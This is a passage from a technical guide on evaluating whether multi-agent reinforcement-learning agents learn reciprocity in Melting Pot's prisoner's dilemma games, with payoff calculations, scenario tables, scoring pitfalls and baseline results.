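| 20 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 0.669 | Yes | Only just |
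| 60 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 80 | 0.45 | No | No |

The exact limits are ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), about 69 steps, for grim trigger and ln(2/3)/ln(0.99), about 40 steps, for tit-for-tat. Beyond these limits, defecting is the better reply, so an agent that learns to defect has learned correctly.

Trained agents in the 2022 game meet about once every 40 steps, so at γ = 0.99 they would be almost exactly at the limit for tit-for-tat. After step 1,000, the chance that the episode ends lowers the value of the next encounter by roughly another 4%, to 0.64. The starting resources have the opposite effect because they narrow the gap between the payoffs. For players who collect five resources each, tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of only 0.59 per encounter, which raises the limit to about 52 steps. Small differences in pace can therefore change the conclusion, so an experimenter shouldn't rely on being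 close to the threshold.

The simplest remedy is a higher discount factor. At γ = 0.999, the limits are about 405 steps for tit-for-tat and 693 for grim trigger. But a higher discount factor doesn't always make cooperation more likely. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues' agents defected more readily when their discount factor was higher, probably because the benefit of removing a rival only comes later.

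### The extra reward for defecting in the 2021 game

In the 2021 release, the player who earned less left the map for 200 steps, and the player who fired won ties. This removal rule gave players another reason to defect.

Let L be what a player would earn by staying on the map with its resources for those 200 steps. Suppose also that two equally committed players are equally likely to fire first. Against a cooperator, a player then has a 50% chance of removal if it cooperates and a 0% chance if it defects. Against a defector, those chances are 100% and 50%. In either case, defecting lowers the chance of removal by 50 percentage points, which is worth an extra L/2.

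The matrix already gives a gain of 1 for defecting, so the total gain is 1 + L/2. If L is 3, the value of one more encounter between cooperators, the gain rises from 1 to 2.5. The four payoffs become 7, 4.5, 2.5 and 0, which is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation is harder to sustain. Both grim trigger and tit-for-tat now need a discount factor per encounter of at least 0.56, up from 0.33 for the matrix alone.

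The removals also kept the discount factor per encounter very low. After each encounter, one of the two players was off the map for 200 steps, so at γ = 0.99 per step, the pair's next encounter counted for at most 0.13 of the present one. That is too little to make cooperation worthwhile for a player whose partner can only retaliate the next time they meet, even without the extra gain from removals. Agents could still react to each other before an encounter, but defection in the 2021 game is weak evidence about whether the same training method could produce reciprocity under better conditions.

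### The Coin Game: right payoffs, weak test

A game can pass the payoff check and still be a poor test of reciprocity. The best-known example is the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. Two players, one blue and one orange, move on a small grid whose edges wrap around. They pick up blue and orange coins, each worth 1 to whoever takes it. If a player takes a coin of its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. A new coin of the same colour then appears at random on the grid.

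Cooperating means leaving the partner's coins alone. If each player takes one coin of its own colour and can also take one of its partner's, the payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, which is a prisoner's dilemma. This simplified calculation is consistent with Khan and colleagues' observation that two players who ignore colour earn 0 on average.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the game was unsuitable for studying strategies that extend over many steps. They compared Shaper, which had memory, with the Good Shepherd, which had no memory and could act only on what it currently saw. Both agents had learned to influence a partner's learning. They did about equally well, even though an agent without memory shouldn't be able to punish a partner for an earlier defection.

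Khan and colleagues found that the way coins reappear explains this. If both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, and a new one has landed on top of them. One player must have taken a coin that wasn't its own colour. The only other possibility is that everything started on the same square, which happens in 0.12% of episodes. The current picture therefore contains evidence of what the players did before, and an agent can respond to it without remembering anything.

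The finding comes from a 3 × 3 grid, but the original game used a 5 × 5 grid. If every square is equally likely, a new coin lands on a particular square one time in nine on the smaller grid and one time in 25 on the larger one. The clue should be much rarer in the original game, so memory may matter more there. The finding is good evidence against the 3 × 3 version, which earlier work on opponent shaping also used, and a reason to test the 5 × 5 version separately.

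Khan and colleagues also found that an experienced agent could pick up all the coins before a new partner reached them, leaving the partner too little reward to learn from. The experienced agent would then score well without influencing its partner's strategy in any interesting way. The researchers largely solved this by changing the observations so that each agent saw itself at the centre of the grid. New learners then collected about as many coins as their experienced opponents. The change doesn't remove the clues about past actions. The game remains in use, and Melting Pot 2.0 includes a version called "Coins" alongside its repeated prisoner's dilemma.

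The same weaknesses could affect an embodied matrix game. During a cycle, missing resources can reveal what a partner has collected. In the PettingZoo port of the 2022 game, the resources return after each encounter, so the map shouldn't show what happened in the previous one. But if the table that appears to list both players' inventories stays visible into the next cycle, an agent could reciprocate without memory by reading it.

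Agents can sometimes solve a game without using memory if it has too little randomness, so Khan and colleagues randomised the positions of resources in their version. There, the Good Shepherd earned less than Shaper, as one would expect if memory was useful. But the Good Shepherd still earned nearly three times as much as each of two naive learners, so a high return alone doesn't show that an agent remembers what its partner did.

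### A checklist before testing an agent

1. Write down the payoff matrix, the starting inventory, what happens to each player after an encounter, and exactly what each agent can observe.
2. Prepare one policy that always cooperates and one that always defects. Both should collect the same number of resources before firing.
3. Play all the pairings, swap starting positions, and estimate T, R, P and S for each player. Check that T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S by more than the sampling error.
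4. Do this for reward per encounter and for return over the episode. If only the first passes, look for differences in pace.
5. Time how long it takes to collect five green resources and five red ones. A large difference means that one strategy is easier to carry out.
6. Measure the average number of steps between encounters with the same partner, and calculate the discount per encounter. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it should be comfortably above 0.67.
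7. Include removals, lost inventories and other consequences of an encounter in the payoffs.
8. Train a copy of the agent without memory. If it does just as well, the score isn't evidence that the agent remembers its partner's behaviour.
9. If the partner will be learning, check that it can collect a normal number of resources when it plays an experienced agent.
10. For every encounter, record both inventories, the time since the last encounter, who fired, and which resources were still available.

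## Testing a trained agent against scripted partners

The easiest way to test a trained agent is to have it play the agents it trained with, but the score is hard to interpret because agents that train together adapt to one another. Two agents that each earn 150 points over 50 encounters may both be playing tit-for-tat, or both may be unconditional cooperators that would earn nothing against a defector.

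When Leibo and colleagues introduced Melting Pot in 2021, they trained some agents on their own reward and others, which they called prosocial, on the average reward of all players. In a Stag Hunt game and in Bach or Stravinsky (where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes), two types of prosocial agent earned about as much in training as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar partners, they scored closer to an agent that moved at random. These agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

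Melting Pot keeps its test partners out of training. Agapiou and colleagues let researchers train agents in the game by any method and for as long as they like, provided they don't train on the test set. Each test scenario combines the game with a particular type of partner. The main score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding what their partners earn. In the two-player game, that is the return of the single agent under test.

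The focal agent's network weights stay fixed during the test, but its recurrent memory lets it respond to what its partner did earlier in the episode. If it reciprocates, it must have learned to do so in training, with different partners.

### How the designers build a partner

Tit-for-tat takes one line of code in the ordinary repeated game, but in the spatial game it also requires movement and aim. DeepMind's designers divide the work between a neural network, which controls the movements, and a hand-written rule, which picks the network's current goal. They call this method "Puppet", and it has four steps:

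1. The designers choose a set of goals based on events that the game engine reports, such as a player collecting a resource.
2. They train the network to pursue these goals. The network receives the picture and a code for the current goal, which changes at random intervals, and earns reward for following it.
3. They write a short Python program made up of statements of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour". For tit-for-tat, two goals would be enough, collecting green resources and collecting red ones, and the program would choose between them according to what the focal agent held at the last encounter.
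4. They run 10 to 30 episodes of each candidate with other fixed players, some of them unfamiliar, and reject candidates that don't behave as intended.

The partners also have to handle focal agents they did not encounter in training. Leibo and colleagues therefore included in the training group some agents that learned from the game's ordinary reward and were likely to resemble the agents under test.

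A partner built this way doesn't always follow its rule. It may try to cooperate when the focal agent has already taken the nearby green resources, or the focal agent may fire before the partner has finished collecting. Agapiou and colleagues describe one of their partners in Bach or Stravinsky as "imperfectly copying". Both the partner's goal and its inventory are therefore worth recording at each encounter, because the inventory is what the focal agent actually played against.

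The rule also needs a definition of defection, which a focal agent may learn to get around. For example, a tit-for-tat partner might retaliate only when most of the focal agent's inventory is red. If the partner holds six green resources and one red, and the focal agent holds four green and three red, the focal agent earns 3.37, compared with 2.84 if it had matched the partner's inventory, while the partner earns 1.94. The focal agent can do this at every encounter because the partner doesn't retaliate.

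### The ten scenarios

Melting Pot has ten scenarios for the two-player game, numbered 0 to 9. The table below lists eight different partners. Scenario 0 uses either a cooperator or a defector, and scenario 9 is a noisy version of scenario 8.

The table shows the expected return of four agents over 50 encounters, assuming that both players always commit fully to one strategy. The selective exploiter defects until its partner first defects, then cooperates for the rest of the episode.

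| Scenario | Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Selective exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | 150 | 250 | 150 | 250 |
| 2 | Defects | 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 3 | Grim trigger, one strike | 150 | 54 | 150 | 6 |
| 4 | Grim trigger, two strikes | 150 | 58 | 150 | 11 |
| 5 | Tit-for-tat | 150 | 54 | 150 | 147 |
| 6 | Tit-for-tat with noise | 135 | 54 | 90 | 133 |
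| 7 | Cooperates, then switches to defection | 75 | 150 | 99 | 126 |
| 8 | Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | 0 | 54 | 121 | 148 |

The last three rows depend on three assumptions:

- In scenario 6, the partner defects in 10% of the encounters where tit-for-tat would cooperate.
- In scenario 7, the partner switches after 25 encounters.
- In scenario 8, one defection is enough to make the partner switch to tit-for-tat, which it starts by cooperating.

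Actual returns will be closer together because of the starting resources. For example, if both players collect five resources before each encounter, always defecting against a cooperator earns 208 instead of 250, and mutual cooperation earns 142 instead of 150.

**Fixed partners (scenarios 0 to 2).** Always defecting earns the most against both a cooperator and a defector. Agapiou and colleagues still recommend reciprocating, because the focal agent doesn't know which partner it has. Scenario 1 shows whether an agent exploits a partner that never retaliates. Scenario 2 shows whether it can protect itself, but the returns for tit-for-tat (49) and always defecting (50) are too close to tell the two strategies apart. In scenario 0, results against cooperators and defectors should be kept separate, because their average hides how the agent treated each.

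The grim trigger partners in scenarios 3 and 4 make it risky to test whether a partner can be exploited. An agent that defects and keeps defecting scores 100 points more than by cooperating throughout if its partner is an unconditional cooperator, but 96 fewer if its partner plays one-strike grim trigger. If the partner must be one or the other, defecting has the higher expected score only when the chance of a cooperator is above about 49%. Against a two-strike partner, defecting once and then cooperating scores 152, which is 2 points more than cooperating throughout. An agent's first few moves therefore depend partly on which partners it learned to expect in training.

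**Tit-for-tat (scenarios 5 and 6).** Without noise, an agent that defects once and then cooperates earns 149 instead of 150. With noise, an agent that plays strict tit-for-tat does badly because one accidental defection by the partner starts a chain of alternating retaliation, and a second locks both players into mutual defection. It earns about 90 on average, while an unconditional cooperator earns 135. A high return in scenario 6 is therefore evidence that the agent forgives defections, which it can do without reciprocating at all.

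**A partner that turns to defection (scenario 7).** Comparing the agent's choices before and after the switch shows how it responds to defection. A tit-for-tat agent loses one encounter and then defects, while an unconditional cooperator earns nothing after the switch. Total return is misleading here because an agent that defects from the start earns the most.

In scenarios 8 and 9, the partner defects until punished, so an agent needs to retaliate and then forgive. An agent that cooperates, defects once and then cooperates again earns 145 in scenario 8. Strict tit-for-tat earns only 121 because it defects for one encounter too long, after which the two players take turns defecting. If the partner instead started playing tit-for-tat by copying the punishment, both would defect forever and the tit-for-tat agent would earn only 49. The selective exploiter does best of the four agents because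 its opening defection happens to work as a punishment.

Agapiou and colleagues advise the focal agent to start cooperating once it has verified that its partner consistently cooperates. Waiting can be counterproductive, since a tit-for-tat partner copies each defection the agent makes in the meantime. In the spatial game, the agent can avoid this problem by watching the partner collect green resources and switching to green before they meet.

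### Why no average return identifies reciprocity

An agent earns the most against a cooperator by exploiting it, so ranking agents by scenario 1 would put the reciprocator below the unconditional defector. Averaging over several partners doesn't reliably solve this, because the ranking still depends on which partners the tester chooses. Against a cooperator, a defector and a tit-for-tat player, always defecting averages 118 and tit-for-tat averages 116. Adding a one-strike grim trigger player changes the averages to 102 for always defecting and 125 for tit-for-tat.

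An agent's returns across all the scenarios are more informative, but different strategies can still produce similar returns, so a tester has to look at the agent's choices to find out whether it reciprocates.

### Measuring how an agent responds

Experimenters who study people face a similar problem because they can observe a player's choices but not the strategy behind them, as Romero and Rosokha (2023) point out in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Someone testing a trained agent also has only its choices to study at first, but can control the agent's partner and repeat the experiment as often as necessary.

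The first step is to label each encounter by the share of cooperate resources in the focal agent's inventory, for example as cooperation above 0.7 and defection below 0.3, and to report how many encounters fall in between. If the agent usually collects only one resource item before an encounter, nearly all encounters will fall in between, so it's better to compare average shares.

The tester then estimates two probabilities: how often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated at the previous encounter, and how often it cooperates after its partner defected. Suppose that it cooperates after 90 of 100 cooperative encounters and 20 of 100 defecting ones. The difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70, with a standard error of

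√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05,

so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.70 ± 0.10. An agent that ignored its partner would have a difference close to zero if the partner's choices were random.

This calculation treats the 200 encounters as independent, but they often aren't, because one defection can affect the rest of an episode. A safer method is to calculate the difference separately for each episode and use the variation between episodes. Any claim about the training method also requires several training runs, since 200 encounters with one agent measure only that agent.

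Some agents respond to more than the last encounter. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a measure in the Coin Game that counts a player's recent defections and gives older ones less weight. A tester could score a partner's defections across encounters in the same way, for example by halving the weight each time, so that a defection at the last encounter counts 1 and one at the encounter before counts 0.5. This score would help the tester detect an agent that tolerates one defection but retaliates after several.

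### Forcing the partner to defect

A large difference between the two probabilities can have other causes. If green resources run short for a while, both players will collect more red ones, and they may appear to be retaliating against each other. The agent's own habits can also produce a misleading result. Suppose an agent cooperates for ten encounters, defects for ten and repeats this regardless of its partner. Because tit-for-tat copies the agent's previous move, the agent cooperates after 80% of its partner's cooperative moves and 20% of its partner's defections. The difference is 0.60, even though the agent has ignored its partner.

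Eccles and colleagues measured influence more directly in Cleanup, a five-player game in which players must clean a river to make apples grow. They trained a network on recorded games to predict players' actions, then measured how much information about one player changed its predictions for another. Some agents, called imitators, earned extra reward for matching how cooperative another agent had been. With a hand-written measure of cooperation, that agent's influence on the imitators was 0.97, compared with 0.30 in the opposite direction. With a learned measure, the values were 0.35 and 0.21. Ordinary selfish agents had an influence of 0.27 on one another, so the evidence of influence on the imitators is much stronger with the hand-written measure. Because the method relies on prediction, it can also show influence between two players who are only responding to the same thing.

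Forcing the partner's choice rules out most of these explanations. The tester picks encounters at random and in each one randomly assigns the partner to collect green or red, overriding its usual rule. The assignment doesn't depend on the state of the map or on anything the agent has done, so a consistent difference in the agent's next choice must result from the partner's choice. This is easy with a Puppet partner, because the tester only has to change its goal.

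It's even better to save the game and the agent's memory just before the partner starts collecting, then run the game from that point twice, once with each goal. Repeating this with different random seeds gives a direct comparison that isn't possible with human players.

The agent may see its partner collecting red and retaliate before they meet, so the tester should record the agent's inventory at the forced encounter as well as at the next one. The agent may also be reacting to its own reward. An agent that plays "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). After cooperating, it responds to a defection just as tit-for-tat does, but after mutual defection it cooperates. The tester therefore needs to separate the results by the agent's own move at the previous encounter.

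### Recognising each pattern

The table shows what to expect when a partner that normally cooperates makes one forced defection in the middle of an episode.

| Behaviour | Before the forced defection | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Unconditional defection | Defects | Defects |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Defects once, then cooperates |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Sometimes defects once, then cooperates |
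| Grim trigger | Cooperates | Defects for the rest of the episode |
| Selective exploitation | Defects | Cooperates for the rest of the episode |
| Endgame defection | Cooperates | Cooperates until near the end, then defects |

Grim trigger is easy to miss if the tester combines all the encounters. Suppose the partner defects only at encounter 5 of 50. A grim-trigger agent cooperates through encounter 5 and defects from then on. It therefore cooperates after 4 of the 48 cooperative moves it can respond to, or 8%, and does not cooperate after the defection. These figures look much like unconditional defection. Plotting the agent's cooperation rate against the number of encounters before or after the forced defection makes the change obvious. Using only one forced defection per episode also helps, because later ones would have no effect on this agent.

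Endgame defection can look like grim trigger if the forced defection happens late. A tester can tell them apart by varying when the forced defection occurs and including episodes without one. An agent playing grim trigger starts defecting after the forced defection, while an endgame defector starts at about the same point in every episode. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) reports a related difficulty with human players who knew that their robot opponents used grim trigger. Some players defected after cooperating, perhaps because they expected the match to end soon. The experimenters could only infer that reason from the players' choices, but a tester can vary the episode length to see whether a trained agent starts defecting at a different point.

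### Normalised scores and how they can mislead

Returns vary a lot between games, so Melting Pot converts them to a common scale:

score = (agent's return − random agent's return)/(exploiter's return − random agent's return).

The random agent ignores what it sees and picks its actions by chance. The "exploiter" trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return, for a billion steps in the 2022 release. Despite its name, it doesn't necessarily exploit its partner, since a successful exploiter would learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

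A score of 0 usually means an agent did as badly as the random agent, and 1 means it did as well as the exploiter. The standard for a good score is therefore successful exploitation. Suppose the random agent earns 10 in both fixed-partner scenarios. Tit-for-tat would score (150 − 10)/(250 − 10) = 0.58 against a cooperator and (49 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.98 against a defector, while always defecting would score 1 in both. An agent that cooperated fully with the cooperator would thus appear to have done only moderately well.

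The scores of the two reference agents, the exploiter and the random agent, can also be misleading. Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios in seven groups of games where an exploiter did no better than the random agent. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners. None of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios is on the list, but beating a random agent doesn't prove that an exploiter found the best reply. The best reply to grim trigger could be especially hard to learn, because an exploiter would defect by accident early in training, and cooperating would then gain it nothing for the rest of the episode. Since the partners' rules are known, a tester can avoid this problem by calculating the best return directly.

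The Coin Game produced the most misleading scores. The random agent's return was a large negative number, whereas two agents that have learned to defect usually earn about zero. If the random agent earns −90 and the best agent earns 10, for example, an agent that earns 0 scores (0 + 90)/(10 + 90) = 0.9. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, despite their high scores. Publishing the raw returns alongside the scores would make this kind of mistake easier to spot.

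### The partner's return

Leibo and colleagues proposed the partners' average return as a second measure, which distinguishes exploitation from mutual cooperation in the two-player game. Each cell below gives the focal agent's return over 50 encounters, followed by its partner's.

| Focal agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150, 150 | 0, 250 | 150, 150 |
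| Always defect | 250, 0 | 50, 50 | 54, 49 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150, 150 | 49, 54 | 150, 150 |
| Selective exploiter | 250, 0 | 1, 246 | 147, 147 |

The partner's return also shows when an agent collects just enough green resources to avoid retaliation, because the partner then earns less in every encounter than it would from mutual cooperation. But a low return isn't necessarily a bad sign when the partner defects. A defecting partner earns 54 points against tit-for-tat and 250 against an unconditional cooperator. Evaluators therefore need to compare returns separately for each type of partner, and per encounter if some agents meet their partners more often than others.

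*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public 2023 competition that scored entries only on the focal agents' return. The final evaluation tested 23 teams on 51 unseen scenarios in four games, including the eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Teams with high focal returns often left the test partners with low ones. This problem was worst among hand-written policies, one of which won the contest. Of the eight entries the organisers analysed in more detail, the one with the best overall score did worst in the prisoner's dilemma.

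The ranking stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues recalculated it without the top and bottom quarters of the results, so random variation between episodes doesn't explain it. The entries were good at what the contest measured. In one recorded game about dividing territory, two agents from the same team eliminated the only test partner and then shared the land.

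## What ordinary reinforcement-learning agents do

Two naive learners usually end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection brings more reward from the start of training, whereas reciprocity increases reward only once a partner responds to it, which an untrained partner doesn't do.

### How two learners arrive at mutual defection

Many learning methods follow a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the agent's policy would raise its return fastest. If an agent in the ordinary matrix game cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, a small increase in p lowers the agent's expected payoff by (1 + q) times that increase. The gradient therefore points towards defection for every value of q.

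The table shows two learners that both start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. Each learner lowers this probability by 0.1 × (1 + q) at every update.

| Updates so far | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

After the first update, each agent would have earned 2.48 if its partner had stayed at 0.5. Because the partner made the same change, both earn 1.93. Each update would raise an agent's payoff if its partner did not change, but together the updates reduce both agents' payoffs by more than half.

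In the spatial game, the agents also have to learn to move and fire, but the process is much the same:

1. Untrained agents wander about, pick up both kinds of resource and seldom meet. What a partner holds has nothing to do with what the agent did at the previous encounter.
2. An agent that happens to collect more red resources earns more at its encounters, whatever its partner holds, so training makes collecting red more likely.
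3. The partner changes in the same way. The gain from full defection falls from 1.5 to 1 as the partner stops cooperating, but it never becomes a loss.
4. Once both agents collect only red, an agent that cooperates alone loses by it.

Reciprocity has little chance of developing after that. Because no partner cooperates, an agent's return doesn't depend on how it would respond to cooperation. Even if a partner collects green by accident, training discourages the agent from reciprocating. If the agent sees the partner do this and collects green too, it earns about 3 instead of 5. If it waits until the next encounter to collect green, and the partner has gone back to red, it earns about 0 instead of 1.

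### What would make reciprocity pay

For cooperation to pay, the partner must already respond to it. Let r be the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperated, minus its probability of cooperating after the agent defected. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, and a partner that ignores the agent has r = 0. Cooperating now costs the agent 1 + q. It raises the agent's next payoff by r(4 − p), where p is the agent's own probability of cooperating next time. If g is the discount factor per encounter, cooperation pays when

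g × r × (4 − p) > 1 + q.

For two agents that still cooperate half the time, this means g × r > 0.43. With encounters 40 steps apart and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, g is 0.67, so r has to be above 0.64. A partner would meet this threshold if, for example, it cooperated about 83% of the time after the agent cooperated and 18% of the time after the agent defected. A new network is very unlikely to behave like this by chance.

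If encounters are more than about 84 steps apart, the discount factor between them, g, falls below 0.43, and cooperation isn't worthwhile for these agents even with a perfect tit-for-tat partner. Agapiou and colleagues note that less-trained agents take longer to interact, so the next encounter counts least while the agents are learning their first behaviors.

To connect the partner's response with its own earlier choice, an agent also needs memory, some information about what the partner did, and enough practice with both. Agapiou and colleagues cut each episode into 100-step sequences for training, and at the usual pace each sequence would contain only two or three encounters. The agent learns the value of cooperation only if it cooperates repeatedly while its partner is responding.

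### When simple Q-learners cooperate

Mutual defection isn't inevitable, as experiments with a simpler method show. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. The state is whatever the agent knows when it chooses, such as the players' last moves. After each round the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[payoff + γ × the highest value in the next state].

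The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. After three updates, the original estimate keeps 73% of its weight at α = 0.1 but less than 2% at α = 0.75. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks at random.

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which two Q-learners played each other at many combinations of α and γ. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, and ε was 0.01. There were three outcomes:

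- With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, the agents cooperated at a high level.
- With a low learning rate and a low discount factor, some cooperation survived.
- In the remaining region, both agents defected.

A low learning rate probably helps because the partner behaves erratically while it learns, and an agent that forgets quickly can't average over that behaviour. Near the boundaries between these regions, one agent sometimes earned much more than the other.

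The cooperating agents used win-stay, lose-shift. This rule lets players escape mutual defection, since both have just had a bad payoff and so switch to cooperation. An agent must know its own last payoff or both players' last moves to follow the rule, so an agent whose state contains only its own last move can't. Zheng and colleagues also report that changing what each player perceives can greatly alter the outcome, especially when the players perceive different things.

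Ding and colleagues' payoffs made cooperation unusually easy. Suppose one player defects once against a partner playing win-stay, lose-shift, then follows the same rule itself. It earns T, then P, and then the two return to cooperation. Cooperating throughout earns R twice, so the defection fails to pay when

R + γR ≥ T + γP, which simplifies to γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With Ding and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold discount factor is 0.2. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, so the rule can't sustain cooperation at any discount factor below 1. The starting resources in the 2022 Melting Pot game reduce the threshold to 0.93 per encounter for players who collect five resources each. But if encounters are 40 steps apart and γ = 0.99 per step, the discount factor is only 0.67 per encounter, which is still well below the threshold. The Q-learning result therefore shows that independent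 learners can learn to cooperate, but it is weak evidence that they would do so in the same way in the spatial game.

### Learners that move

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues' 2017 games, Gathering and Wolfpack, gave early evidence of how independent learners behave in a world with space and time. In Gathering, the same kind of learner became a cooperator or a defector depending on its environment. But the experiments measured general tendencies, so an agent that left its rival alone might have done so because apples were plentiful, not because it was reciprocating.

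Other studies put Q-learners on a lattice, a grid whose sites each hold at most one player. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) uses a 100 × 100 grid on which each player plays its neighbours in the four adjacent sites. A player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, between 1 and 2 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. In the first experiments, the learning rate was 0.75, the discount factor 0.8 and ε 0.02.

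When players couldn't move, cooperation increased as the grid became emptier, because more players were isolated. With only a tenth of the sites occupied, many had no neighbours, so their choices made no difference and they cooperated about half the time. Cooperation also survived on crowded grids, even when the temptation to defect was high. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to the payoffs, because nobody earns anything once everyone defects. A player surrounded by defectors gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to prefer defection. In the usual game it does, because P is greater than S.

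The researchers then let players choose to move to an empty neighbouring site, and varied the probability that a move succeeded. This made only a small difference. Cooperation was lowest when moves rarely succeeded or the grid was nearly full, perhaps because cooperators were stuck next to defectors who kept earning from them.

In another experiment, players could either copy their most successful neighbour or move. Cooperation disappeared at almost every density and rate of movement. It survived mainly when players moved slowly and occupied around 59% of the sites, which allowed cooperators to form clusters that defectors couldn't easily invade. When players could also stay put and keep the same strategy, cooperation persisted in conditions where it had previously died out.

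Although the players move, this test is very different from an embodied matrix game. A lattice player chooses C or D in one action and plays the same move against all its neighbours. It doesn't spend time collecting resources and can't watch a partner prepare. Most importantly, the only state in Mangold and colleagues' model is the player's own last strategy, so a player has no record of what any particular neighbour did. Clusters can protect cooperators on a lattice even without reciprocity.

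### The 2021 Melting Pot scores

Leibo and colleagues published returns for trained agents in the eight-player prisoner's dilemma of 2021. They used three learning methods:

- A3C is an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates the return, to judge whether an action did better than expected.
- V-MPO has almost the same network but updates it in a different way.
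- OPRE, which its designers made for games with several agents, first selects one of a set of general behaviours and then the individual actions.

For each method, the researchers trained one group of eight agents on their own rewards and another on the average reward of all eight players. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The ranges below cover the three methods. The last column gives the return of an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test.

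| Players on the map | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents from the same group | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 | – |
| One agent, seven cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 | 55.7 |
| Six agents, two cooperators | 10.7–10.8 | 11.9–13.8 | 11.5 |
| Six agents, two defectors | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 | 7.8 |
| Four agents, four partners that seek out cooperators | 7.4–8.2 | 3.2–3.4 | 10.1 |
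| One agent, seven two-strike grim-trigger players | 33.3–52.3 | 7.5–10.1 | 60.8 |
| One agent, seven one-strike grim-trigger players | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 | 36.8 |

The first row strongly suggests that agents trained on their own reward almost always defected against each other. Every encounter in this version removed one player, so eight players could have at most seven encounters per round. Four rounds allow 28 encounters, an average of seven per player. Mutual defection would earn each player about 7 points, and mutual cooperation about 21. The two groups' returns are close to these values.

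The same agents earned three to four times as much when they visited seven cooperators. An agent that always collects red earns 1 from a defector and 4 from a cooperator, whether or not it recognises its partner, so unconditional defection is enough to explain both rows.

The grim-trigger rows aren't evidence of reciprocity, although they look more like it than the other rows do. A3C agents trained on their own reward earned 52.3 with partners that retaliated only after two defections, which is (52.3 − 5.0)/(60.8 − 5.0) = 0.85 on Melting Pot's normalised scale. But an agent could score well with these partners by defecting, the behaviour the scenario seems designed to punish, because retaliation came late and winning an encounter let the agent stay on the map and meet the next cooperator.

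Agents trained on shared reward had the opposite problem. When two of the eight players were defectors, these agents' average return fell from around 20 to just over 6, because every cooperator who met a defector had to leave the map.

The agents' poor results among seven cooperators can't be due to defectors, however. At 3 points per encounter, a return of 6 means two encounters in the whole episode. Green resources may have run out, a problem that Agapiou and colleagues describe in the 2022 version of this scenario. The agents may also have learned to be passive. When one of two cooperators has to leave, the average reward is much the same whichever one leaves, so training on shared reward gives an agent little reason to fire first. Leibo and colleagues mention the related "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent receives reward for what others do.

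With one training run per method, the differences between A3C, V-MPO and OPRE are hard to interpret. The gap between agents trained on their own reward and agents trained on shared reward is more convincing because it appears with all three methods.

### The two-player baselines

Agapiou and colleagues trained new agents for the 2022 release. They kept the three methods but renamed A3C "ACB" (actor-critic baseline), and did three training runs of each method instead of one. In the two-player game, the five agents in each run played in changing pairs.

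The training setup had changed too. ACB and OPRE gained PopArt, which V-MPO already had. PopArt rescales estimated returns so that the same settings work in games with large and small rewards. Across the whole suite, the three methods now ranked ACB, V-MPO, OPRE, whereas the 2021 ranking had been V-MPO, OPRE, A3C. Agapiou and colleagues think PopArt is the main reason for ACB's improvement, which is a reason not to credit a result to the general type of algorithm. They hadn't tuned each method carefully, and offer the scores as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve.

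The paper reports that agents trained on shared reward did best on the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't specify whether this applies to the two-player game, the eight-player game or both. Its learning curves show only average returns, which aren't enough to determine whether the agents reciprocated.

The discount factor also limits what we can conclude from the two-player baselines. All the agents used 0.99 per step, which is almost exactly the threshold for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation at the usual pace of play. An agent that defected may therefore have failed to discover reciprocity, or it may have correctly learned that reciprocity would not increase its return.

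### Why shared reward did better in 2022

Shared reward lowered returns in five of the six 2021 tests with unfamiliar partners but had an advantage in 2022. Both results can be right, because the 2022 game is much less harsh on cooperators now that a defector can't stay on the map after a win and exploit another player.

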